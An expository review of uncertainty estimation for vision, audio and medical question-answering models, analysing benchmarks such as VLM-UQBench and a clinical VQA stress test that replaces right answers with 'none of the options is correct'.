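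But the single-answer benchmarks contain more ambiguous questions than the objection assumes. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, report that about 16% of TriviaQA questions are ambiguous. Their accuracy figures, however, are consistent with one another only if the Qwen model that labelled the questions for them marked nearly half as ambiguous. Several uncertainty estimates still perform well on TriviaQA, so they can be useful despite some ambiguity. The harm from ambiguity probably depends on how often a model actually divides its answers between the alternatives.

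Evidence from the original MAQA collection is mixed too. *MAQA* (2024) reports that when questions had several answers, AUROC fell much more on its own general-knowledge questions than on AmbigQA, which matches the order in Tomov and colleagues' results. But according to Staliūnaitė and colleagues' summary of the study, entropy and agreement between replies still performed well. One possible reason is that the original questions ask for all the right answers, so a model that lists heat, fuel and oxygen every time shows no variation between replies.

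Accepting several reference answers is the simplest remedy, but it only fixes the grading. In the invented diabetes example, all three drugs already count as correct, yet the AUROC still drops to 0.69 because the entropy hasn't changed.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained a small network to predict whether a question is ambiguous and used its output to adjust the predicted chance of error. With Qwen3 14B on TriviaQA, this raised the PRR of semantic entropy from 0.64 to 0.76. When they combined their six uncertainty estimates, the gain was smaller, from 0.79 to 0.81.

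It isn't clear that information about ambiguity produced these gains. The network predicted ambiguity poorly, with an AUROC of about 0.62 on TriviaQA. When the researchers used the actual ambiguity labels instead, the PRR of semantic entropy rose only to 0.67. If information about ambiguity had produced the gains, the actual labels should have helped at least as much as poor predictions of them. The network's output may have contained other information about whether the answer was right.

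Another approach is to check the question for ambiguity before looking at the answers. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) estimates ambiguity from the different ways a question can be read. A system that finds two readings can ask the user which one they meant, then measure uncertainty on the clarified question. This suits "When was that building constructed?", but it won't help with the fire triangle, where the question is already clear and has three right answers.

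## Degraded images and vague questions: VLM-UQBench

When a photograph is blurred or a question makes no sense, a model should make more mistakes and its uncertainty should rise. *VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this difficulty claim on VLMs and concluded that uncertainty estimates are only weakly tied to the errors that poor inputs cause. This fairly describes how uncertainty scores change when an input gets worse, but most of the scores are better at detecting those errors than the changes suggest.

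The first version of the study, from February 2026, tested four older VLMs. The revised version tests nine, including Gemma 4 12B, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and reverses one of the original findings. The results below come from the revision unless stated otherwise.

### Labelled photographs and scenes with known answers

The first part of the benchmark uses VizWiz, a collection of photographs that blind people took and asked questions about. For each question, five crowd workers had marked the reasons why people might answer it differently. Wang and colleagues used these votes to form four groups, and three experts removed unclear cases:

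- Clean (150 questions): at most one vote for a poor image, and at most two for any fault in the question.
- Poor image (150): at least four votes for low image quality.
- Vague question (150): a usable image, but at least three votes for an invalid or subjective question.
- Mismatch (122): all five workers agreed that the question was ambiguous, or all five agreed that the image didn't contain the answer.

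In 113 of the 122 mismatch cases the reason was ambiguity, so this group says little about missing evidence.

VLM-UQBench uses these 572 questions to test whether an uncertainty score is higher for faulty inputs than for clean ones. The AUROC therefore measures how well the score detects faulty inputs and doesn't depend on whether the answers are correct.

The second part does check correctness, using CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of simple objects. Each scene comes with a full list of its objects and their positions, so a program can compute the answer to a question. The researchers wrote 600 questions about attributes, counts, existence and spatial relations, then removed 138 whose answers proved wrong or not unique, leaving 462.

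VLM-UQBench also includes clean inputs altered by controlled edits. Seven types of edits damage the image, for example by blurring it or adding noise. Five change the question through typos, dropped words, shuffled phrases or a rewrite by GPT-4o. The last three create a mismatch between the image and the question by making the question ambiguous, asking about something out of view, or covering the relevant part of the image.

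The nine general uncertainty estimates include token-probability scores, P(True) and four scores based on ten sampled answers. Only those four work on the Gemini models, which don't expose the probabilities that the other five need.

### Detecting a faulty input

Semantic entropy separated the faulty inputs from the clean ones moderately to very well. The table gives its AUROC for each group.

| Model | Poor image | Vague question | Mismatch |
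|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

Mismatch was the hardest fault to detect on every model except Gemma 4 12B, although poor images were almost as hard on two of the Gemini models. In the first version of the study, poor images were the hardest, so the order evidently depends on which models are tested.

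These figures support the difficulty claim for obvious faults. An app for blind users could reasonably use such a score to suggest taking another photograph. But the app couldn't determine from the score alone whether to ask for a better photograph or a clearer question, since degraded images and vague questions both raise it.

### Answer length and refusals

The number of words in the answer, a much simpler signal, sometimes did better. On Gemma 4 12B, it detected poor images with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.77 for semantic entropy. This seems to be mainly because the model declined to answer 71% of the questions about poor images and only 3% of the questions about clean ones. The next table lists the models by how often they refused. Its third column gives the best of the four sampling scores after the researchers removed the effect of answer length.

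| Model | Length alone | Best score, length removed | Refusals, poor image / clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.87 | 0.67 | 71% / 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.84 | 0.62 | 63% / 3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.76 | 0.73 | 51% / 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.78 | 0.51 | 46% / 2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (rerun) | 0.75 | 0.79 | 27% / 2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.74 | 0.72 | 24% / 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.71 | 0.81 | 19% / 0% |
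| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 0.65 | 0.82 | 19% / 2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.50 | 0.85 | 8% / 1% |

Answer length worked better for models that refused more often. To remove the effect of length, Wang and colleagues calculated the AUROC in two ways and kept the lower result. One compared only answers of identical length, and the other subtracted the trend that length followed on clean inputs. They had decided before seeing the results that a score must reliably exceed 0.60 to pass. With degraded images, Gemma 4 12B, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite failed. For Gemma 4 12B and Gemini 3.1 Pro, adding an uncertainty score to length changed the AUROC by only 0.01 in either direction. With vague questions, all eight models they tested passed.

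The 0.51 for Gemini 3.1 Pro depends heavily on how length is controlled for. It rises to 0.66 if length is measured on the full answer instead of its first 20 tokens, and to 0.73 if the comparison keeps only lengths that are common in both groups. The 20-token limit also cut off 84% to 97% of the VizWiz answers from five of the open models, so their measured lengths hardly vary and the control can remove little of the effect of length.

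Length is a confounder here, much as it was in Santilli and colleagues' proof about marking, but a refusal is also useful information. An answer stating that the photograph is too blurred to read expresses uncertainty directly. Sampling scores can miss this, because ten refusals agree with one another and so indicate high confidence. P(True) may fail for a similar reason, since "I can't tell from this photograph" is a true statement. On Gemma 4 12B, its AUROC for poor images was 0.29, meaning that confidence was usually higher on the poor images.

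A prompt experiment fits this explanation. Adding "Answer with a short phrase" to the questions reduced refusals on poor images from 27–71% to 11–43% across four models. On Gemma 4 12B, the best uncertainty score for poor images rose to 0.88, above length at 0.82, and P(True) rose from 0.29 to 0.79. Developers who change a prompt's wording may therefore need to choose their uncertainty estimate again.

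### How often an edit raises the score

For the edited inputs, the study uses two measures. The uncertainty-rise rate is the share of inputs whose score goes up after an edit. The hallucination consistency coefficient is the correlation between the size of the change and whether a right answer turned wrong. Here is an invented example with five photographs, all answered correctly before blurring:

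| Photograph | Score before | Score after | Change | Answer turned wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | +0.8 | yes |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | +0.2 | yes |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | +0.4 | no |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | +0.1 | no |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | no |

The score rose for four of the five, a rate of 0.80. The correlation between the change and the new errors is 0.58.

Sampled scores vary by chance and a tie counts as no rise, so the baseline rate is slightly below 0.50. It was 0.45 to 0.48 when the researchers compared two sets of answers to the same unedited input. Adding noise to the image gave rates of 0.61 to 0.80 across seven models, and rewriting the question to ask for an opinion gave 0.69 to 0.81. Rewriting it to be subtly ambiguous gave 0.46 to 0.55, barely above chance.

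The researchers then counted how many combinations of model, dataset and edit were reliably above the baseline across four models. With equal numbers of samples on both sides of the comparison, 112 of the 168 image-edit combinations were above it, as were about half of the 120 question-edit combinations and 10 to 14 of the 40 mismatch-edit combinations.

Edits meant to be harmless, such as recompressing the image, trimming its border or paraphrasing the question, left the rate within 0.02 of the baseline.

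Ambiguity also raised the score when it led to different answers. In a CLEVR scene with a metal cube and a metal sphere, removing "yellow" from "What shape is the yellow metal object?" leaves two possible answers. Edits like this gave rates of 0.76 to 0.88 on three models, 0.22 to 0.28 above a control edit that kept the answer unique. Some of the rise came from answers that listed both objects. The subtle rewrites may have failed to raise the score because the model still chose the same object each time, so its answers didn't vary.

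### Rising scores and new errors

Blurring the image changed 27% to 54% of all counting answers from right to wrong, depending on the model, while shuffling the words of the question changed 1% to 14%.

These figures depend heavily on the marking rule. A rule that looks for the string "3" misses "three", and would have marked only 12.7% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers to the unedited counting questions right, instead of 98.7%. Since an answer must be marked right before an edit can turn it wrong, no edit could then turn more than 12.7% of answers wrong. The results in the first version of the study match this limit, with no edit turning more than 12.7% of its Qwen model's counting answers wrong. The revised figure for blurring is 49.3%.

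Wang and colleagues computed the correlation between rising uncertainty and new errors for seven VLMs, ten edits, four question types and every available score, which gave 1,902 usable combinations. The 95% interval was entirely above zero in 693 combinations and entirely below zero in 115. If there were no relation, about 48 would be above zero by chance, so a relation exists, but it is usually weak, with a median correlation of 0.14.

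In 597 of the combinations, fewer than ten answers turned wrong, which is too few to detect anything but a strong correlation. An interval that includes zero therefore often reflects too little data. The combinations also share models, questions and sampled answers, so they are far from 1,902 independent tests.

The researchers also computed AUROC, using only questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit:

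| Score | Change after the edit | Score on the edited input alone |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Probability of whole answer | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Average token entropy | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| P(True) | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Pointwise mutual information | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| All nine scores | 0.60 | 0.69 |

The second column matters more in practice because a deployed system that receives a blurred photograph has no sharp copy to compare it with. Subtracting the earlier score can also lose information, as the invented example shows. Photograph 2 has the highest score of the five after blurring, but it was already uncertain before, so its score had little room to rise. Ranking by the score after blurring gives an AUROC of 1, compared with 0.83 for ranking by the change.

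If 80% of the answers stay right, an AUROC of 0.60 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.14 under Salgado's conversion, and 0.69 to about 0.27. The first is weak by the usual convention and the second is close to moderate. Two of the nine scores pull the overall figures down. P(True) did no better than guessing. Pointwise mutual information, which is meant to measure how much the input adds to what a language model would have written without it, did poorly because the standard library took the comparison probability from a pass that already included the image and question. With a text-only comparison, available for three models, its AUROC on edited inputs was 0.71. The other seven scores had medians between 0.70 and 0.73.

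Gemini 3.8 Flash used part of its output allowance on hidden reasoning, so many of its answers were cut off before they gave a conclusion. Of its 969 new errors, 775 involved a cut-off answer. Excluding these errors lowered the median AUROC for the change in score from 0.66 to 0.50, so for this model the score had mostly been detecting unfinished answers. The same exclusion made almost no difference to the results for the other two Gemini models.

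### Estimates designed for images

General uncertainty estimates ignore how a model uses the image, which might explain some of their failures. The study therefore includes five methods designed for VLMs. VAUQ hides the parts of the image that the model attends to most and measures how much the model's uncertainty changes. SVAR measures how much the model attends to the image while answering. Dropout Decoding measures the spread of the words that the model associates with each part of the image. VL-Uncertainty blurs the image and rephrases the question, then groups the answers by meaning. The researchers trained BICR, a probe, on CLEVR answers marked right or wrong and taught it to give lower confidence when a black image replaces the original.

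Each cell gives the AUROC for poor images, vague questions and mismatch.

| Method | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Average token entropy (general) | 0.79 / 0.81 / 0.75 | 0.74 / 0.70 / 0.67 |
| VAUQ | 0.80 / 0.82 / 0.76 | 0.77 / 0.71 / 0.71 |
| SVAR | 0.83 / 0.82 / 0.68 | 0.61 / 0.72 / 0.70 |
| Dropout Decoding | 0.81 / 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.62 / 0.47 / 0.35 |
| VL-Uncertainty | 0.61 / 0.65 / 0.67 | 0.58 / 0.55 / 0.57 |
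| BICR | 0.90 / 0.89 / 0.54 | 0.53 / 0.46 / 0.55 |

Only VAUQ beat plain token entropy in every case, and by at most 0.04. BICR detected two of the faults very well on Qwen but was close to useless on LLaVA. VL-Uncertainty's edits seem to add little, since sampling the unchanged image and question the same number of times did about as well. None of the five methods was designed to identify which kind of fault is present.

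Newer methods may do better. In *UMPIRE*, Lau, Dao and colleagues (2026) present a method that combines the spread of sampled answers in the model's embedding space with the probability of each answer. They report that it detects errors better than existing methods on images, audio and video, but Wang and colleagues did not test it.

### Which answers are wrong

*Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs* (Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues, September 2026) tested the within-model claim directly on VLMs. It used twelve open models and five sets of image questions, with GPT-4o marking the answers. Its main finding is that the best estimate depends on answer length. The table shows each estimate's average AUROC for detecting wrong answers and the number of model runs it needs per question.

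| Method | Runs | Short | Sentence | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Highest token entropy | 2 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| P(True) | 2 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Semantic entropy | 11 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Kernel language entropy | 11 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

Kernel language entropy is a version of semantic entropy that uses degrees of similarity between replies instead of sorting them into groups. This helps when ten replies scatter over five or six groups and the group sizes are no longer very informative.

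The three columns use different questions, so length might not be the cause. MM-Vet is a better test because the models answered the same 218 questions once briefly and once in detail. Accuracy was nearly the same (55.4% and 54.6%), but with longer answers the AUROC of the highest token entropy fell from 0.74 to 0.57, while that of P(True) rose from 0.63 to 0.73. One uncertain token can decide whether a one-word answer is right, but the most uncertain token in a long answer often reflects only a choice of wording.

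Temperature also affects how well entropy tracks correctness. Models often generate answers at a low temperature, 0.1 in this study, which puts nearly all the probability on one token. Entropy measured in that run had an AUROC of 0.62 on short answers, and the 0.75 in the table required a second run at temperature 1. Of the readable stated confidence values, 80.7% were at the maximum, whether or not the answer was right.

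P(True) was the only estimate that clearly improved with model size. Its average AUROC rose from 0.66 at 2 billion parameters to 0.75 at 26 billion and above. This is hard to reconcile with its failure in Wang and colleagues' study, unless refusals and the prompt's wording explain much of that failure.

Seifi and colleagues also used refusals as a sign of uncertainty. They asked each question again with the instruction to reply "unknown" if unsure, and flagged the original answer whenever the model did so. Combining this flag with an uncertainty estimate chosen by answer length raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.81 on short answers and from 0.72 to 0.79 on sentence-length ones.

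Even so, the estimates are far from perfect. Suppose a model is right on a share a of questions and the user accepts errors in at most a share r of the answers given. With a perfect ranking, the model could give all its right answers and add wrong ones until they made up r of the total, which would cover a ÷ (1 − r) of the questions. With 62% accuracy and r = 20%, that is 78%. The best single method reached 51% on short answers. On long ones it reached 36% out of a possible 70%, though grading is cruder there because one wrong detail can make a whole answer count as wrong.

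### Models that listen

Studies of audio models found similar AUROCs but disagree about which method is best. Kuan, Huang and Lee (2026), in *Walking Through Uncertainty*, compared five methods on three models. Semantic entropy and P(True) generally beat token-probability scores on questions about speech, sounds and music, but the ranking became unstable on tests of invented sounds and unanswerable questions. Grace and Wang (2026), in *Broadening Uncertainty Estimation for Audio Question Answering Across Methods, Formats, and Inputs*, tested four models on five benchmarks and found the reverse on multiple-choice questions, where the probability of the first token (AUROC 0.74) beat the entropy of ten sampled answers (0.71). The results probably differ because Grace and Wang had the models begin with the option letter and used that letter's probability directly, while Kuan and colleagues computed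 token scores over whole replies.

Grace and Wang also removed the recording altogether and left only the question and its options. This is a more extreme version of blurring an image, and it tests the difficulty claim and the within-model claim on the same data. Accuracy fell by 17.8 percentage points, from 57.7%. The entropy of sampled answers rose on all five benchmarks, from 0.54 to 0.67 on average, as the difficulty claim predicts. But the rise was small for models that could hear nothing. (With natural logarithms, an even split between just two options scores 0.69.)

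At the same time, the scores became worse at picking out wrong answers. Removing the recording lowered the AUROC of first-token probability by 0.108, while removing the question lowered it by 0.010. Without the recording, a model can only guess from the wording of the question and options, and some guesses will be right by luck. No estimate can separate the lucky guesses from the unlucky ones, so the scores can show more uncertainty when an input gets worse and still become less useful for deciding which answers to trust.

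## Medical images with the right answer removed

In *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA*, Fazla, Testoni and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language models on visual question answering (VQA) with medical images. They kept each image and question but replaced the right answer with "None of the options is correct". Accuracy fell sharply, while average uncertainty hardly changed. They conclude that clinicians can't rely on current uncertainty estimates to catch a model's errors where the model is weak. That holds for the models and methods they tested, but much of the drop in accuracy comes from the models' tendency not to choose "none", which is a different fault from a poor uncertainty estimate.

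### The standard test

The questions come from GMAI-MMBench, which was built from 284 medical datasets. Fazla and colleagues took 210 questions for each of eight kinds of image: CT, MRI, X-ray, endoscopy, histopathology (tissue samples), microscopy, dermoscopy (close-ups of skin) and fundus photography (the back of the eye). They asked twelve VLMs each of these 1,680 questions up to 40 times, with the options in four different orders and ten samples per order. The prompt asked for a concise answer that began with the option's letter, so the models did not reason before answering.

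Three of the eight uncertainty methods use token probabilities: the probability of the option letter, the average over the whole reply, and the probability of the least likely token. Sampling consistency and semantic entropy compare the sampled replies, which is easy here because two replies that choose the same option mean the same thing. PRO computes the entropy of the sampled replies' probabilities. EigenEmbed and the radial dispersion score turn the replies into sentence embeddings and measure how far the embeddings lie from their average.

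The models answered 34% to 47% of the questions correctly. The highest AUROC for any combination of model and method was 0.72, and many were between 0.50 and 0.65. At 45% accuracy, an AUROC of 0.72 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.38 under Salgado's conversion, and 0.55 to about 0.09. The probability of the option letter generally ranked answers best.

Small technical decisions affected the scores of the weaker methods. With a general-purpose embedding model, EigenEmbed scored between 0.47 and 0.53 on eleven of the twelve VLMs, which is no better than guessing. An embedding model trained on biomedical text raised its scores to between 0.52 and 0.63.

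The calibration results are harder to interpret than the AUROCs because the expected calibration error (ECE) depends partly on how the scores were rescaled. Most of these scores have no natural upper limit, so the researchers set the top of the scale at the 99th percentile of each model's scores on 1,000 other questions.

### Good on MRI, close to useless on tissue samples

Fazla and colleagues split the results by type of image for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the most accurate of the twelve models. It got 69% of the MRI questions right, and its uncertainty estimates also worked best on them. It got 34% right on endoscopy and 32% on histopathology, where every method had an AUROC below 0.60, though the option letter's probability came close. Each method's AUROC differed more between MRI and histopathology than the best and worst methods differed on the full set of questions. A hospital would therefore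 gain more from knowing which types of image the model handles well than from choosing the best method.

Guessing explains part of this pattern. Suppose every question has four options, and a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among them. If it knows the answer to a share k of the questions, its accuracy is a = k + (1 − k)/4. Now give the model an ideal uncertainty score, which is low whenever it knows and high whenever it guesses. This score puts every known answer ahead of every wrong one, but it ties the lucky guesses with the unlucky ones, so

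AUROC = 0.5 + 0.5 × k/a

At 69% accuracy, as on MRI, k is 0.59 and the AUROC is 0.93. At 32%, as on histopathology, k is 0.10 and the AUROC is 0.65, even with a score that detects guessing perfectly. Overall accuracy of 34% to 47% gives AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.81, which makes the observed best of 0.72 look less poor. Real models can score above these values because they can often rule out an option or two without knowing the answer, or below them because some of their mistakes are confident.

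Accuracy and AUROC often rose together across the eight types of image, but not for every model and method. Fazla and colleagues computed the Pearson correlation between the two for all 96 combinations of model and method. It was at least 0.5 in 74 of them and at least 0.7 in 43. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B with the option letter's probability it was 0.90, but for MedGemma-4B with semantic entropy it was only 0.06. For Molmo-7B with the option letter's probability it was −0.495, meaning that AUROC tended to be lower on the types of image where the model was more accurate. Each correlation rests on eight points, so a coefficient between about −0.7 and 0.7 does not differ reliably from zero.

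### One question in three versions

One question in the benchmark shows a photograph of a retina and asks how severe the patient's diabetic retinopathy is. (Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the eye's blood vessels.) Suppose the photograph shows mild disease. The stress test then consists of these three versions:

| Version | Options | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No retinopathy; mild; very severe; advanced | Mild |
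| "None" added | No retinopathy; mild; very severe; advanced; none of the options is correct | Mild |
| Right answer replaced | No retinopathy; none of the options is correct; very severe; advanced | None of the options is correct |

Adding "none" tests whether an irrelevant extra option distracts the model. It lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 6.8 percentage points, while replacing the right answer with "none" lowered it by 12.3 to 32.7 points. The next table gives results for seven models. The last two columns show how much average uncertainty, on a scale of 0 to 100, changed after the replacement.

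| Model | Accuracy, "none" added | Accuracy, answer replaced | Uncertainty, option letter | Uncertainty, sampling consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | −1.6 | −30.8 | +2.1 | +0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −1.5 | −32.7 | −1.9 | −1.5 |
| Molmo-7B | −0.4 | −32.3 | −28.3 | −3.5 |
| MedGemma-27B | −2.0 | −27.6 | 0.0 | +6.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | −2.8 | −26.5 | +1.9 | +1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | −6.8 | −15.6 | +2.4 | +11.3 |
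| GPT-4.1 mini | −6.5 | −12.3 | +0.6 | +0.4 |

Average uncertainty rose in 56 of the 96 combinations, although Fazla and colleagues write that it rarely rose. The median change was only 1 point and the largest was 12, far too little to match the loss of accuracy, so calibration worsened. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B with sampling consistency, accuracy fell by 32.7 points and the ECE rose by 32.8, as expected when an overconfident model's confidence doesn't change.

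Qwen2.5-VL-72B looks like an exception, but most of the rise in its uncertainty may be a response to the new "none" option rather than to the missing right answer. When "none" replaced the right answer, the model's accuracy fell by 16 points, its uncertainty, measured by sampling consistency, rose by 11 points, and its ECE rose by only 2.5 points. When the researchers added "none" and kept the right answer, the same uncertainty score rose by 18 points. In all twelve models, this score was higher after the addition than after the replacement, but a score that detected missing answers should have been higher after the replacement.

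Format also explains the strangest figure in the table, Molmo-7B's 28-point drop in uncertainty, because adding "none" had already lowered its uncertainty by 24 points.

The scores also separated right answers from wrong ones less well once the right option was gone. AUROC fell in 93 of the 96 combinations. For EigenEmbed it was below 0.5 in all twelve models, between 0.14 and 0.46, so right answers tended to get higher uncertainty scores than wrong ones. After the replacement, the only right answer is "none". When a model chose it at all, it was evidently unsure, but it chose wrong diagnoses with its usual confidence. EigenEmbed may exaggerate the effect, because a reply that rejects all the options is worded very differently from one that names a disease.

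### Poor uncertainty or reluctance to choose "none"?

After the replacement, a model's accuracy is the share of questions on which it chose "none". That share ranged from 1.6% to 31%, and for ten of the twelve models it was below chance. Random guessing would select "none" about a quarter of the time on a four-option question, so these ten models' low scores reflect a bias against choosing "none", not just a lack of knowledge.

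Giving little probability to "none" can also keep a model's uncertainty from rising when the right answer is removed. Suppose a model gives the retina photograph these probabilities: mild 0.70, no retinopathy 0.20, very severe 0.05, advanced 0.05. The researchers replace "mild" with "none", and the model gives "none" a tenth of the probability it gives "no retinopathy". If the relative weights of the other options stay the same, the probability of "no retinopathy" rises to 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.02), or about 0.63. The model's top choice is now wrong, but its probability is only slightly lower than the 0.70 that "mild" had. Option probabilities measure how much better one option looks than the others on the list, so they can reveal that the whole list is bad only if the model puts weight on "none".

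*LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) describes this behaviour in text models. The drop in accuracy is also well documented. Kadavath and colleagues saw a version of it in 2022, and in *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025), accuracy fell from 63.2% to 28.5% when "none of the above" replaced the right answers.

Models' choices also depend on how the option is worded, which suggests reluctance. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) removed the right answers from text-only medical questions and tested 17 language models. Several models, including all four from the Gemma 3 family, chose "none of the above" less often than chance. On difficult clinical cases, GPT-5.2 chose it about half the time, but chose "I don't know" only 25% of the time and "I need assistance" only 20% when either was offered instead. The clinical facts were identical in all three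 conditions, so the model's knowledge cannot account for the difference.

Showing answer options seems to make models less likely to decline to answer. In *VisionTrap* (2025), a set of unanswerable questions about images, GPT-4o declined 57% of the questions in one category with answer options and 89% without them.

Reluctance is only part of the explanation. Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026), in *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, made the same replacement on photographs of birds and dogs. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which Fazla and colleagues also tested, chose "none" on only 3% to 4% of the questions when the options described similar species or breeds without naming them. When the wrong options had nothing to do with dogs, it chose "none" almost every time. The model can therefore reject plainly wrong options, but it fails when one is close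 enough to the right answer, partly because it doesn't distinguish the two. Many medical questions have options this close, since neighbouring grades of a disease look alike.

Models' internal activations may also contain information about missing evidence that their answers don't reflect. For *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) wrote questions about everyday photographs, half of which could not be answered from the image. On average, open models declined 11% of the unanswerable questions and closed models declined 16%. A simple measurement on the internal activations of Qwen2.5-VL-3B separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.90. When asked directly whether each question was answerable, open models correctly identified 78% of the unanswerable questions and closed models 95%, but they also rejected 23% and 32% of the answerable ones, respectively. The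 study did not involve removing an option from a list, so the result applies to the medical test only by analogy.

The stress test is therefore good evidence that these scores do not show when the right answer is missing, but weaker evidence that the models contain no information that could reveal it. The distinction doesn't help a clinician who sees only the score. It matters to a developer because asking the model separately whether any option fits could help in a way that a better entropy formula could not.

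Results from the two strongest models offer some support for this. When the researchers added "none" beside the right answer, the AUROC of sampling consistency rose by 12 points for GPT-4.1 mini and by 8 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. One plausible reason is that these models sometimes picked "none" on questions they could not answer, so their repeated answers varied more on those questions. Adding the option also lowered accuracy by about 7 points.

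### Which right answers flip

Fazla and colleagues also tested whether a model's uncertainty before the edit predicted which of its correct answers would become wrong afterward. The table gives the AUROC of these predictions.

| Model | "None" added: option letter | "None" added: sampling consistency | Answer replaced: option letter | Answer replaced: sampling consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
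| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Molmo-72B | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| MedGemma-27B | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| MedGemma-4B | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.53 |

Adding an irrelevant option mostly changed answers that were already uncertain. Uncertainty scores predicted failures less well when "none" replaced the right answer, and in 12 of the 96 combinations their performance was close to or below the baseline. For MedGemma-27B, the score based on the least likely token had an AUROC of 0.35, so the model's more confident answers were more likely to fail.

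A plausible explanation for the weaker result is that, once the right option is gone, a model can stay correct only by switching to "none", and it is more likely to do so if it was confident in the original answer. A model that had chosen "mild" with low confidence would choose another listed option, such as "no retinopathy".

Ordinary variation between runs may explain some of the predicted flips behind the stronger result. If a model picks "mild" in 55% of runs and "no retinopathy" in 45%, its answer will often change when someone repeats the unedited question, and sampling consistency measures this tendency. Fazla and colleagues did not repeat the unedited questions as a control, so the study doesn't rule this out. It is also easier to predict whether a model will change its answer than whether the answer is right, because correctness depends on the patient as well as the model.

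The number of flips is also uncertain. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the figures behind the table above imply that 25% of the right answers flipped when "none" was added, but an appendix table lists 82 of 598, or 14%. The same appendix lists 94 wrong answers that became right. Together, the appendix counts would mean that the model's accuracy rose, but its reported accuracy fell by 6.8 points, which fits the 25% figure better.

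Fazla and colleagues suggest using uncertainty to identify the fragile part of a benchmark score, though they don't present this as a ready tool. A report of 47% accuracy, for example, would include an estimate of how many of those right answers would stay right after a small change of format. This use seems reasonable because it concerns averages and doesn't depend on any single prediction being correct.

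### Edited questions, older models and methods that need training

Removing the right option from a list does not always make "none" the right answer. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made the same edit to 100 text questions from a medical licensing exam. A clinician checked each one and confirmed "none" as the right answer in 68. Fazla and colleagues did not have clinicians check their questions. If a similar share of their edits failed, some of the answers they counted as confident mistakes were defensible.

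Bedi and colleagues also let the models reason step by step. On the 68 confirmed questions, the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini lost 9 and 16 percentage points, while the four others lost between 26 and 38. In Guo and colleagues' tests, step-by-step prompts raised the rate of choosing "none" by only 2 to 9 points on average. Fazla and colleagues used a short-answer prompt, which probably made their result somewhat worse than it would be for a model that reasons.

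The way the researchers recorded answers may have hidden some useful caution, because none of the eight scores counts a refusal as a warning. They could not extract an option from 7.9% of the replies by Qwen2.5-VL-72B and 2.9% of those by LLaVA-OneVision-8B. These failed replies included garbled text, but also refusals and complaints that the image was poor or did not match the question. Most of the refusals concerned counting, severity grading and histopathology, which include some of the hardest material in the test.

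Most of the twelve models date from 2024 and 2025, and later ones read medical images better. In *MedQ-Deg* (2026), which used a different set of medical images, GPT-5 scored 64.5 and GPT-4.1 mini scored 47.0. In *MedQA-MM* (2026), which used another set, GPT-5.4 scored 73.3%. But newer models don't always have better uncertainty estimates, as they should if AUROC follows accuracy. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models from three families, including Qwen3-VL and InternVL3, mostly on radiology images. All eight were overconfident, by 19 to 34 percentage points. For the three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, AUROC on closed questions, such as yes-or-no ones, was between 0.52 and 0.66, much the same as in the older models. On open questions it was mostly higher, up to 0.76.

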